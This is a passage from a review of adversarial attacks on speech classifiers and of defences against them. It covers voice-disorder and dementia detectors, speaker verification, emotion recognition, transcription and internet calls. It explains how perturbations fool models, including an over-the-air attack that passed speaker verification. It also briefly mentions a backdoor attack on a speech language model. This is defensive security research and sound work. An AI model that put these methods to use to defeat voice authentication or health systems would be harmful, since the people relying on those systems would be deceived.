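The short commands may matter more for security than the long sentences, because the attack interferes with speaker recognition only when the target phrase is much longer than most commands. If an attacker alters a recording of a phone's owner so that it transcribes as "open the door", a device that checks both the words and the voice would still recognise the owner.

### Voice disorders

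Health has had much less attention. Perelli, Panzino and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning-Based Voice Disorder Detection Systems*, knew of no earlier attack on systems that detect voice disorders such as polyps, cysts and paralysis of a vocal fold. They used two sets of short recordings:

- **HUPA**, from a Spanish university and hospital, with 100 healthy and 100 disordered voices.
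- **A subset of the Saarbrücken Voice Database**, with 260 healthy and 260 disordered voices, all holding the vowel "ah" at normal pitch.

They built six detectors by combining two kinds of input, mel spectrograms and MFCCs, with several classifiers. Some used a small convolutional network and others MobileNetV3Small, a compact network pretrained on photographs. In some, a support vector machine made the final decision. Each detector cut a recording into overlapping snippets, judged each snippet, and took a majority vote.

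All the attacks tried to make healthy voices seem disordered. Nobody can conclude from them how easily an attacker could hide a real disorder.

The simplest attack added a steady tone between 50 and 150 hertz. The tone's frequency made little difference, but its loudness mattered a lot. The detectors recognised between 70 and 90 percent of healthy voices before the attack, but below 40 percent with the loudest tones. Perelli and colleagues describe tones at that level as a significant disturbance to the listener, so this resembles a test with loud interference more than a hidden attack. Detectors using MFCCs withstood the tones better than those using spectrograms.

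Changing the pitch also made every detector worse, but by less than the loud tones did. The size of the change seemed to matter little, except for a shift of one semitone. The researchers describe lowering the pitch by five semitones as a slight modification, but it lowers a 200-hertz voice to about 150 hertz, which is easy to hear. A change like that can alter the correct answer in emotion recognition, but not here, because the correct answer depends on the state of the speaker's vocal folds. Still, a doctor who heard the altered recording might also suspect a disorder, and no doctor took part in the experiment.

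The gradient attacks needed the smallest changes to work. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent both fooled detectors at a budget of 0.001, especially those built on MobileNet, while the small convolutional networks were harder to fool. A larger budget didn't always help. At 0.1, projected gradient descent pushed the scores towards "disordered", as intended, but the fast gradient sign method pushed them towards "healthy", apparently because its single large step went past the region where the gradient was reliable.

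It is doubtful whether these gradient attacks would produce a usable recording, because the attacker altered snippets one at a time and the snippets overlap heavily. The MobileNet detectors used 200-millisecond snippets that started 40 milliseconds apart, so each moment of sound belonged to about five snippets. The other detectors used one-second snippets that started 100 milliseconds apart, so each moment belonged to up to ten. Attacking neighbouring snippets separately would usually require different changes to the same sound. An attacker with a real recording has to find one set of changes that wins the majority vote.

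The test sets were also small. The HUPA test set, a fifth of the database, has 40 recordings. Only about 20 are from healthy speakers, so a single recording moves the result by about 5 percentage points. The experiment shows that these detectors are sensitive to small computed changes, but not how often someone could falsify a diagnosis.

### Which pauses suggest dementia?

*Towards Interpretability of Speech Pause in Dementia Detection Using Adversarial Learning* (Zhu, Tran and colleagues, 2021) used an adversarial search to study a classifier rather than defeat it. The classifier, WavBERT, detects Alzheimer's disease from how people describe a picture of a kitchen scene. It transcribes the speech with wav2vec and measures pauses by counting the blank symbols in the output. It writes a comma for a short pause and a full stop for a long one, and a language model classifies the punctuated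 text.

The search changes only punctuation. At each step, it tries every way of adding, deleting or replacing one mark and keeps the change that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct answer. A single change lowered average accuracy from 82–83 percent to 70–72 percent.

The changes the program chose show what the model relies on. In the simplest version, which marked only long pauses, 357 of the 360 first changes that pushed a healthy person's result towards Alzheimer's disease added a pause. When the program pushed a patient's result the other way, about three quarters of the first changes deleted a pause. Pauses between "is" and another verb, as in "is ... drying", had a particularly strong effect. In the training data, long pauses in that position occurred only in patients' speech.

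Other pauses that influenced the dementia classifier had less to do with the patient. Some were next to words that wav2vec had garbled, and others were in the interviewer's instructions, such as "tell me". A doctor would want to know that the classifier reacts to the interviewer's pauses.

This search edits pause marks inside the system, between the transcription and the final decision, and never produces an altered recording, so it is not a realistic attack. To get the same effect, an attacker would have to insert or remove silence in the audio, which could also change the transcript. Listeners might notice, and since pausing is a real sign of dementia, a longer pause could mislead a doctor as well as the model. Zhu and colleagues point out that people pause for many reasons unrelated to their health, so the same weakness could cause mistakes without any attacker.

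### Sex, age and the remaining tasks

There is less evidence for other traits. Sex has been a target twice, in the 2017 evasion experiment and in Fortier and colleagues' backdoor attack on a speech language model. The backdoor also worked on age, but it required poisoned training data, so we can't tell from it how far a small perturbation could move a clean model's age estimate.

None of these experiments attacked a classifier for accent, spoken language, depression, Parkinson's disease or deception. Other experiments may have, but the results on emotion, identity and voice disorders can't be used to estimate how vulnerable those classifiers are. Results for sex and emotion differed widely even in Gong and Poellabauer's matched experiment, so the success rate for one task is a poor guide to the rate for another.

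The tasks also differ in what an attacker would have to change. Accent and spoken language depend partly on which speech sounds a person uses and in what order, so an attack might have to affect many moments of a recording. A Parkinson's classifier might use a sustained vowel, as the voice-disorder detectors did, but it would detect a different condition. A judgement about depression may draw on a long interview or several recordings, so an attacker may have to alter more audio. Before testing attacks on a deception classifier, researchers would have to show that it can detect lies by people it was not trained on.

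## Do the attacks work outside the laboratory?

In most of the experiments on emotion, traits and health, researchers computed a perturbation for one recording, added it digitally and fed the result directly to the model. Someone trying to fool a call centre or a smart speaker would lose control of the signal at several points before it reached the model.

### From a file to a room

A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies better than others, and so does a microphone, so the parts of a perturbation arrive in different proportions from those the attacker computed. The room then adds echoes. Sound travels about 34 centimetres in a millisecond, so a reflection that takes a path 3.4 metres longer than the direct one arrives 10 milliseconds late. At 16,000 samples per second, that is 160 samples. Engineers summarise these effects in a room impulse response $h$, the signal that the microphone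 would pick up if the loudspeaker played a single click. Any other sound arrives as a sum of delayed copies:

$$(h*\eta)_i=\sum_j h_j\,\eta_{i-j}$$

Gradient attacks depend on giving each sample of the perturbation the right sign, but mixing a sample with earlier ones can change its sign. Timing errors do similar damage. If a perturbation starts two samples late, which is an eighth of a millisecond at a sampling rate of 16,000 hertz, its components at 4,000 hertz are inverted.

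Background noise can also undo a finely tuned perturbation, as it did with Carlini and Wagner's examples. Lossy compression can remove a quiet perturbation because it discards detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, which is where an attacker would hide one. A traditional telephone line carries 8,000 samples per second, so any part of a perturbation above 4,000 hertz is lost.

With live speech, the attacker has to choose the perturbation before the person has spoken. That rules out designs such as Park and Kim's, in which the perturbation follows the loud parts of a known recording. Companies also seldom let outsiders inspect their models, so the attacker has to compute the perturbation on another model and hope it also works on the company's.

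### One sound for any sentence

A universal perturbation deals with live speech, because it also works on new sentences. To deal with echo, the attacker includes room responses in the calculation. With $x_i$ for the training sentences, $h_k$ for the responses of different rooms and $\ell$ for the attacker's loss, the problem becomes

$$\text{minimise }\sum_{i,k}\ell\big(h_k*(x_i+\eta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\eta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

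The perturbation has to work on average across all the sentences and rooms, so it can't depend on the details of any one of them and usually has to be louder.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their universal attack on speaker verification in a meeting room. They measured the room's response by playing a tone that rose in frequency. A volunteer then read 15 new sentences 1.7 metres from a microphone while a nearby laptop played the perturbation. In attacks between two men, who took turns as impostor and target, the system accepted the impostor every time with the perturbation and never with random noise of the same peak level. The perturbation raised the word error rate of Google's transcription service from 11.4 to 15.0 percent, less than the noise did.

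The perfect score applies only to the speaker identity check. The banking and payment apps that Zhang and colleagues had in mind also check whether the sound comes from a loudspeaker, and about a third of the attacked recordings failed such a check. The researchers also had full knowledge of the speaker model. *Echo* (2023) describes a black-box attack on spoken-command and speaker recognition that uses artificial reverberation as the perturbation.

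### Hiding emotion from a smart speaker

For emotion, the closest we have to field evidence comes from research on helping people hide their own mood. This is easier than tampering with someone else's call. Speakers can put a device next to the microphone, supply samples of their voice and tolerate some noise. They also succeed if the system gives any wrong label.

Testa, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy against Real-Time Speech Emotion Detection via Acoustic Adversarial Evasion*, present a system called DARE-GP. When it detects the wake word "Alexa", it plays a mixture of three tones through a small loudspeaker touching the smart speaker. Each tone lies between 100 and 4,000 hertz and lasts 2.5 to 4 seconds. A steady tone adds energy to its frequency band no matter when it starts, so it doesn't have to be precisely aligned with the speech.

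A genetic algorithm chooses the tones, as in the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, but it looks for one mixture that works on many recordings. The score of a mixture $g$ is the product of two terms:

$$\text{fitness}(g)=\big(\bar d(g)+50\,n(g)\big)\times T(g)$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average drop in the probability that a substitute emotion model gives to the correct label, and $n$ is the number of clips the mixture makes that model mislabel. The term $T$ becomes zero if the tones change even one transcript, so the search rejects any mixture that garbles a command. Otherwise, $T$ falls slightly as the transcription system becomes less confident. Because $\bar d$ can't exceed 1, the search mostly favours mixtures that cause more mislabelled clips.

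Testa and colleagues developed the tones on RAVDESS and adapted them to the two actresses of TESS using a tenth of their recordings. They then tested the tones digitally on seven other emotion models. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed a correct emotion label to a wrong one and left the transcript correct. The success rate was 85 percent on a simple four-emotion model and 67 to 69 percent on five others, but only 30 percent on a model built on wav2vec. The last figure is the most relevant to current products, because most recent systems use similar encoders.

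In the same test, the other attacks succeeded less often when the words had to remain intelligible. Gradient attacks on the models' features fooled the substitute model on more than 90 percent of clips, but their success rate was zero because the sound rebuilt from those features was too garbled to transcribe. Among the voice distortions Gao and colleagues had used, frequency warping succeeded on 19 to 46 percent of clips and the McAdams transformation on at most 8 percent.

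In the physical tests, a loudspeaker played the actresses' recordings to an Amazon Echo and an Echo Dot, and the researchers downloaded what the devices had recorded. At 30 centimetres, the tones succeeded on about 81 percent of clips with both devices. At 2.7 metres, they succeeded on 71 percent with the Dot. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, could also detect the wake word and start the tones by itself. It needed 0.15 seconds to do so, and the success rate fell only from 76 to 74 percent.

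The word error rate stayed between 1 and 2 percent. At 30 centimetres it was 1.2 percent, which means roughly one sentence in twenty contained an error, because TESS sentences all have the same four-word form, such as "Say the word burn". Real commands vary more than that. The loudest tones reached 50 decibels in a room with 46 decibels of background noise. Of the 19 students who tried the system, 17 called the sound noninvasive or inaudible.

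Testa and colleagues' physical results lack an important control, because they don't report how often the emotion model failed on speech played through the room without the tones. Playback and echo can cause errors by themselves. They also don't name the emotion model they used. The 81 percent result would be striking if that model resembled the wav2vec model, but would add little to the digital figures if it was one of the weaker ones. They didn't compare the chosen tones with random ones either.

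The tones didn't work on people the researchers hadn't adapted them to. Each household would therefore have to record labeled emotional speech before the protection worked.

### Perturbing internet calls

The researchers did not vary compression in either the meeting-room or the smart-speaker experiments. Mathov, Ben Senior and colleagues (2020), in *Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations*, tested it on real calling software. They attacked the transcription network DeepSpeech. In their scenario, an eavesdropper transcribes a call and passes the text to a program that detects its topic, so the study concerns words and includes no emotion or speaker model.

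Mathov and colleagues tested a microphone for callers. Its microcontroller repeatedly adds a three-second universal perturbation to the digital signal, so the perturbation never passes through the air. They computed the perturbation on 2,500 audiobook clips with full knowledge of DeepSpeech, then played 60 recorded debate speeches to the microphone. The perturbation was about 17 decibels below the speech and still audible, which they accept for the sake of privacy.

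The table shows the share of a speech's ten most likely topics that the eavesdropper's program still found. Lower is better for the caller.

| Where the eavesdropper listens | Universal perturbation | Two kinds of random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's computer, before Skype | 10% | 36–38% |
| After Skype | 20% | 32–42% |
| After Zoom | 19% | 28–30% |
| After Slack | 18% | 33–34% |
| After Google Meet | 23% | 30–35% |

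The perturbation survived all four programs but lost much of its advantage over noise. Protection also varied greatly between speakers. After the audio passed through Skype, an eavesdropper who trusted only confident detections found a true topic in none of the speeches by four of the ten speakers, but in 62.5 percent of those by another. Many programs also suppress background noise, and Mathov and colleagues found that an eavesdropper could cancel most of the perturbation using a short stretch without speech. They suggest playing the perturbation only while the caller is talking.

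### Removing the emotion or hiding the words

Another way to hide a speaker's emotion is to replace the voice instead of adding sound to it. In *Emotionless*, Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle (2019) trained a network on RAVDESS to convert happy and angry speech to neutral speech, then rebuilt the audio with a vocoder. On about 40 recordings, the accuracy of an emotion recogniser fell by 96 percent, while a speaker recogniser did almost as well as before. If people also hear the result as neutral, it is not an adversarial example, but that distinction doesn't matter to a user who wants privacy.

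The average word error rate was high, at 35 percent, or about two words in a sentence as short as "Kids are talking by the door". A voice assistant would misunderstand many commands, although the paper claims that speech recognition suffers only minimally. A user would also need a device that records each command, converts it and plays it to the assistant. When Testa and colleagues had students try a mock-up of such a system, nine of 19 were unwilling to use it, while all 19 were willing to use the tones. *Exploring Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses* (2025) proposes a simpler option, in which users disguise their emotions from large language models with ordinary audio-editing functions.

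A clinic may need the sound of a patient's voice but not the words. In *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (July 2026), Kenne, Anaadumba and Alam tried to hide the words while keeping the sound in 552 spoken descriptions of a kitchen scene by people with and without Alzheimer's disease. They computed a perturbation on wav2vec 2.0 to change nouns and verbs in the transcript while keeping hesitations. They smoothed it with a running sum so that it would disturb pitch, loudness and pauses less.

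On the protected speech, the transcription system Whisper had a word error rate of 100 percent. The best dementia classifier scored 0.79 on the F1 measure, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.83 on unprotected speech. A classifier that depends on a transcript, such as WavBERT, would presumably fail on the protected recordings.

These results are less impressive compared with the simple alternatives that Kenne and colleagues also tested. Blanking out a few frequency bands gave a word error rate of 98 percent and an F1 score of 0.77, and adding plain noise gave 92 percent and 0.75. With about 110 test recordings, F1 differences of 0.02 to 0.04 could easily be due to chance. A targeted attack that changed only nouns and verbs would leave the other words intact, so an error rate of 100 percent suggests that the perturbation disrupted Whisper's transcription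 without producing the intended text.

Measured by signal-to-noise ratio, the added signal was much stronger than the speech, at −11.6 decibels for patients and −7.4 for healthy speakers. It may sound quieter than that, because the running sum stays constant between the targeted words, and a constant offset has power but makes no sound. Kenne and colleagues ran no listening test and worked only with audio files.

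### What if the listener retrains?

The company or eavesdropper may be able to defeat any of these designs by training a new model on protected speech. For example, a model trained on thousands of recordings with three added tones may learn to ignore the tones.

Testa and colleagues assume that a provider cannot train its model to resist the added tones. They argue that the provider never receives a user's clean speech or true emotions, so it has no labels to train on. But the provider could add random tones between 100 and 4,000 hertz to public emotion recordings, which already have labels, and train on those. Although each household has different tones, a large enough training set would cover most combinations.

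The researchers also tested filters. Cutting out 10 hertz on either side of each tone lowered the attack's success rate by at most 8 percentage points, and no filter lowered it by more than 9. The researchers explain that the cuts also remove speech that the emotion models need. Retraining therefore looks more promising, because a model trained on speech with these gaps might learn to do without the missing frequencies.

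Voice conversion should in principle resist retraining better, because a model cannot recover emotion that has been removed from the signal. But some emotion may remain. The method of Aloufi and colleagues changes the spectrum but apparently not the timing, which also varies with emotion. They tested it on an existing recogniser, not one trained on converted speech.

The dementia study comes closest to testing retraining. Kenne and colleagues seem to have trained their dementia classifiers on protected recordings, and the good results show that a model can adapt to the perturbation and use the information that remains. An eavesdropper could try retraining a transcription model in the same way, but the study tested Whisper only without retraining. Kenne and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify speakers from protected speech. Its failure proves little, because their speaker test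 had an equal error rate of 53 percent even on the original recordings, no better than guessing.

A company can also store the recording and try better models on it for years, while the user has to choose the protective sound before speaking. Later analysis doesn't matter to an attacker who wants a single wrong decision, such as opening a door, once that decision has been made.

### Conditions met in a single experiment

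The table compares the three studies that used physical equipment.

| Condition | Zhang and colleagues | Testa and colleagues | Mathov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model judges | Speaker identity | Emotion | Words |
| Perturbation played aloud | Yes | Yes, touching the device | No, added digitally |
| Live human voice | Yes | No, recordings | No, recordings |
| Sentences new to the attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
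| Attacker doesn't know the model | No | Yes | No |
| Internet-call compression | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison with random noise | Yes | No | Yes |

Testa and colleagues come closest to a realistic attack on emotion recognition because they combined new sentences, playback in a room, commercial devices and unknown models. But they measured success only on acted recordings, and they pressed a loudspeaker against the target device, which made the attack easier. None of the three studies used an ordinary telephone line, and none made an emotion model give a chosen label over the air. An outsider who wanted a call centre's system to label an angry caller as calm would have to do both, without samples of the caller's voice or a device beside the caller's phone.

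## Which defences hold up?

A company can protect an emotion recogniser by training it on attacked speech, by cleaning each recording before classifying it, or by rejecting recordings that look altered. Researchers have tried all three on speech. Most report large gains, but often against an attacker who ignores the defence, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

### Attackers who adapt

Suppose a developer places a cleaning step $C$ in front of the classifier $f$. In the easier test, a researcher computes a perturbation on $f$ alone and checks whether cleaning removes its effect. An adaptive attack targets the whole system. With $J$ for the loss, the attacker's problem is

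$$\text{maximise } J\big(f(C(x+\eta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\eta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

The gradient now has to pass through $C$. If $C$ rounds its input, a tiny change usually leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero. If $C$ contains random steps, the gradient differs on every run. A standard gradient attack may then fail even though damaging perturbations exist within the budget. Most of the defences examined in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* depended on effects like these. An attacker can get around them by computing the gradient through a smooth approximation of the rounding, or by averaging it over many random runs.

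Retraining alone adds no step that an attacker could overlook, so the equivalent test is a strong attack computed over many iterations on the retrained model itself.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training process. Its usual objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging perturbation within the budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked clips, with the loss averaged over them. In each round, the program attacks a batch of clips using the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked clips. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers use a practical attack instead. If that attack is weak, the model may learn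 to resist only weak attacks.

Ren, Baird and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and protecting against adversarial attacks for deep speech-based emotion recognition models*, used the fast gradient sign method on spectrograms from DEMoS. This was the attack that had cut the recall of their undefended networks from about 80 to 20 percent. In the plain variant, clean and attacked clips count equally in the loss. In the similarity variant, the program also penalises differences between the network's final feature vectors for a clean clip, $v$, and for its attacked copy $x'$, $v'$:

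$$L=0.4\,J(\theta,x,y)+0.4\,J(\theta,x',y)+0.2\,\lVert v-v'\rVert_2$$

The table gives unweighted average recall on new speakers, first for clean and then for attacked speech.

| Network | Undefended, clean | Plain, $\epsilon=0.02$ | Plain, $\epsilon=0.10$ | Similarity, $\epsilon=0.02$ | Similarity, $\epsilon=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-4 | 83.6% | 85.6% / 80.0% | 88.0% / 57.0% | 79.7% / 78.4% | 75.2% / 58.5% |
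| ResNet-50 | 81.3% | 81.7% / 77.4% | 84.5% / 67.8% | 79.8% / 77.1% | 73.4% / 49.8% |
| VGG-16 | 83.6% | 84.7% / 80.6% | 87.0% / 71.6% | 82.3% / 82.1% | 83.3% / 76.9% |

Plain adversarial training improved recall on clean speech in all 15 combinations of network and budget. Adding random noise to the training data gave a recall of 83.3 percent, no better than the undefended networks, so the gain didn't come simply from having more varied data. The similarity variant did better on attacked speech in 11 of the 15 combinations but lowered clean recall in 13, although the abstract says both variants improve it.

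Both variants did well on an easy test. Ren and colleagues trained and tested only with the single-step attack, and they don't make clear whether they computed the test attacks on the defended networks or the undefended ones. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* found that image networks trained on single-step attacks can learn to make those attacks ineffective while staying vulnerable to others. An iterative attack on the defended emotion networks would have shown whether this had happened.

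### Training across many devices

Chang, Laridi and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Speech Emotion Recognition*, ran that kind of test in a different setting, federated learning. Users' devices train copies of a shared model on their own recordings and send only the updated parameters to a server, which combines them. Because every participant holds a copy of the model, a white-box attacker is more plausible than usual. In each round of the defended version, a device uses its latest model to attack a random half of its clips, then trains on the altered and unaltered clips together.

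The researchers added a second defence for use after training. The system stretches each spectrogram from 373 by 64 cells to a random, slightly larger size, then pads it to 380 by 66. This shifts the perturbation away from the cells the attacker meant to change.

| Recall on DEMoS | No defence | Random resizing | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 94.1% | 92.8% | 95.2–96.0% | 94.6–95.3% |
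| Fast gradient sign | 20.8% | 47.9% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 10.0% | 41.6% | 87.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepFool | 3.0% | 71.3% | 2.0% | 72.3% |

The 87 percent under projected gradient descent is the best evidence here that adversarial training helps an emotion model, because the attack is iterative and apparently ran on the trained model. But the attack took only five steps, and Chang and colleagues tested each model only on the kind of attack it had trained on. All the speakers in the test data also appeared in the training data, which makes both tasks easier.

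DeepFool defeated even the model trained on DeepFool examples. Chang and colleagues suggest that its perturbations fit one model too closely for training to generalise from them. Another, simpler reason is that DeepFool has no fixed limit on the size of its changes and continues until the label changes or it runs out of steps, so it will defeat almost any model. Chang and colleagues don't report whether adversarial training forced DeepFool to make larger changes, which would be a more informative measure of the defence.

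Random resizing's success against DeepFool is probably fragile for a related reason. DeepFool stops just past the boundary between two emotions, so a small disturbance can push the clip back across it. The attacks in the experiment also did not account for the resizing. If the padding can fall on any side, there are only 175 combinations of size and position, and an adaptive attacker could average the gradient over all of them.

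### Network design and data augmentation

Some researchers hope that a model built to cope with noise will also cope with attacks. Latif, Rana and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Architecture Enhancing Robustness to Noise, Adversarial Attacks, and Cross-corpus Setting*, combined densely connected convolutional layers, an LSTM and a highway network, whose gates control how much information skips a layer. They also varied the training data, by changing the speed of clips by 10 percent and by blending pairs of clips and their labels, a method called mixup:

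$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

Without augmentation, the network had a recall of 64.1 percent on clean speech for four emotions from IEMOCAP. The fast gradient sign method lowered this to 35.2 percent and the basic iterative method to 32.8 percent. With both kinds of augmentation, recall was 44.0 percent under the first attack and 37.4 percent under the second. Guessing gives 25 percent, so even the best version was only 12.4 percentage points better than guessing under the iterative attack.

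Everyday noise at 20 decibels did similar damage, with a recall of 37.1 percent before augmentation and 43.1 percent after. The augmentation may therefore have made the model more tolerant of disturbances in general. That is useful but offers limited protection against an attacker searching for the most damaging one.

### Cleaning the recording

The first purifier for emotion recognition came from Latif, Rana and Qadir, in *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition*. They used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks in competition. The generator $G$ takes features of noisy speech, $z$, and outputs a cleaned version. The discriminator $D$ tries to tell the result from the features of real clean speech, $x$:

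$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

On FAU-AIBO, cleaning reduced the error rate from 63–69 percent to 35–38 percent, close to the 32 percent on speech without added noise. On IEMOCAP, it reduced the error rate from 66–70 percent to 46–49 percent, hardly better than guessing between two classes, but that model was weak even without an attack. Training the classifier on random noise helped much less. The paper's tables contain conflicting error rates, so the exact gain is uncertain.

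Latif, Rana and Qadir trained the generator on the same background noises they used in the test, and they acknowledge that the method requires knowing the type of attack. They don't report how cleaning affects speech that hasn't been attacked, and they didn't test the method against an adaptive attack.

A defender seldom knows the attack in advance. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to earlier defences of speaker verification in *Adversarial Defense for Automatic Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*. For emotion recognition, Su and Lee (2022) trained a single network to purify the recogniser's input without specifying which attacks it would face. They report robust protection on IEMOCAP in *Vaccinating SER to Neutralize Adversarial Attacks with Self-Supervised Augmentation Strategy*. This removes the main weakness of the 2018 design, but the purifier is also a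 neural network, so an attacker who has a copy can compute gradients through it.

Newer purifiers often use diffusion models, which rebuild a signal by removing noise in many small steps. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes two such purifiers, one of which also uses text to guide the cleaning. *De-AntiFake* (2025), a study of perturbations meant to prevent voice cloning, describes simpler methods such as filtering and compression as easy to use but ineffective.

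Strong cleaning can also remove the information the classifier needs. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that purification that improves transcription can erase the evidence that a voice is fake. Purification could similarly harm emotion recognition by flattening the pitch, even if it preserved every word. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) checks pitch as well as words after cleaning, and tests of emotion defences should do the same.

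### Attacking the denoiser

Speech denoisers, which could serve as a defence because they are built to remove added noise, can themselves be attacked. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked four open-source denoisers with full knowledge of their parameters. They used a model of hearing to limit the perturbation at each time and frequency, then lowered the limit by 12 decibels. The attacks could make all four denoisers turn understandable speech into gibberish, even when the original recording had almost no background noise.

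Fifteen audio researchers took listening tests on three of the denoisers. They could transcribe almost nothing of the attacked output, while the attacked input remained reasonably intelligible. They matched attacked and original inputs correctly 59 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

The denoiser Full-SubNet+ resisted attack better than the others, but only because its gradients became too large for the attack to use. Adaptive attackers have often overcome this kind of protection. Adding white noise to the attacked speech also helped, but only at levels that impaired normal denoising. Schwarzer and colleagues didn't test an attacker who prepares for that noise.

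The attack requires access to the exact denoiser and about an hour of computation for each utterance, and perturbations made for one denoiser design failed on others. It was also designed to destroy speech, not to change its emotion. Still, a company that puts a public denoiser in front of an emotion model gives an attacker a second network to exploit.

### What neural codecs remove

The clearest example of a defence that looks better than it is comes from transcription. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) passed attacked speech through neural codecs before transcribing it. These codecs represent each moment of sound with entries from a series of codebooks. The first codebook supplies the entry nearest to the encoder's vector, the second the entry nearest to the remaining difference, and so on. Using few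 codebooks discards fine detail, which may include the perturbation.

Whisper's word error rate was 5.3 percent on clean speech. An attack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, designed without accounting for the codec, raised it to 38.5 percent when there was no defence. Three neural codecs lowered the attacked rate to between 8.9 and 11.1 percent, while the conventional formats MP3 and Opus lowered it only to about 19 percent. With wav2vec 2.0, the error rate under attack was higher with MP3 and Opus than with no defence.

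The researchers then tried an adaptive attack that calculates the gradient as if the codec left the sound unchanged. At a budget of 0.005, Whisper's error rate was only about 7 percent. This attacker knew about the codec and had five times the budget, yet did less damage than one who ignored the codec, which is a strong sign that the attack's search method worked poorly.

Choosing the nearest entry works like rounding, so it has no useful gradient. For their second adaptive attack, Prescott and colleagues replaced the choice with a weighted average of all the entries $e_j$ in a codebook. If $r$ is the vector to encode, entry $j$ gets the weight

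$$w_j=\frac{\exp(-\lVert r-e_j\rVert_2^2/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(-\lVert r-e_k\rVert_2^2/\tau)}.$$

Lowering $\tau$ during the search brings the average closer to the real choice, and the final test uses the unmodified codec. This attack caused far more errors with few or a moderate number of codebooks, and largely removed the advantage of using a moderate number. A researcher who stopped after the first adaptive attack would have recommended the wrong setting. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison with an emotion model.

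### Detecting attacks

A detector flags suspicious recordings without changing the classifier. In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) use a denoiser to estimate the clean speech, subtract that estimate from the recording, and train a network to detect from the remainder whether the recording has been attacked.

The detector's area under the curve was 0.982 for eight white-box attacks on one speaker model and 0.961 for four attacks on four speaker models. This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked clip higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

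The researchers tested the detector on unfamiliar attacks by leaving one of the four out of training each time. It still recognised the fast gradient sign method well, with an area under the curve of 0.983 on that attack alone. On the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for especially small perturbations, the area was 0.916 and the equal error rate 14.7 percent. According to the abstract, unknown attacks reduce the area by no more than 0.03, but 0.916 is 0.045 below the result for a detector trained on all four.

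Even the best detector, with an equal error rate of 6.3 percent, would raise too many false alarms in most call centres. If one call in 1,000 is an attack, the detector would flag about 68 genuine calls for each attack it caught. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through. Joshi and colleagues don't report an adaptive test, in which the attacker would try to fool the speaker model and the detector together.

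### Can a system guarantee its answer?

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. The system adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of a recording, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label's true share is at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

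can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, tested randomized smoothing on one-second spoken commands. With $\sigma=0.02$, the system gave a correct, guaranteed answer on 92.1 percent of clips. But the median guarantee covered only perturbations at least 66 decibels fainter than the speech, and many attacks on speech models use perturbations only 20 to 40 decibels fainter.

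A stronger guarantee requires louder noise. With 10,000 noisy copies, $R$ can't exceed about $3.2\sigma$ at their confidence level, even if every copy gets the same label. A four-second emotion clip with a root-mean-square amplitude of 1 has a norm of about 253. To cover perturbations 40 decibels fainter than the clip, $R$ must be 2.53 and $\sigma$ about 0.79, which makes the noise only 2 decibels quieter than the speech. In the 2020 study by Latif and colleagues, the best emotion model had a recall of 34 percent when background noise was as loud as the speech, and 41 percent when it was 10 decibels fainter. Its answers would seldom be consistent enough for a useful guarantee.

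Adding the noise to spectrograms may produce better figures, but the guarantee then covers changes to the spectrogram, not to the sound. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) also found smoothing useful for defending speaker recognition against attacks that limit the largest change to any sample, though they claim no guarantee against these attacks. Certified bounds exist for speaker recognition and transcription, but apparently not for speech emotion recognition.

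Little other work from 2025 and 2026 tests defences on emotion. Mousavi and colleagues aim to make the shared encoder robust, which could benefit emotion recognition and the other tasks built on it. Their scoring uses four attacks and is stricter than the tests in the earlier emotion studies. For backdoors, *SpeechGuard* (2026) filters triggers out of spoken commands and reports that attack success fell by more than 90 percent. However, *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* calls for defences designed for emotion models.

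The table compares the defences for which researchers report results on attacked speech.

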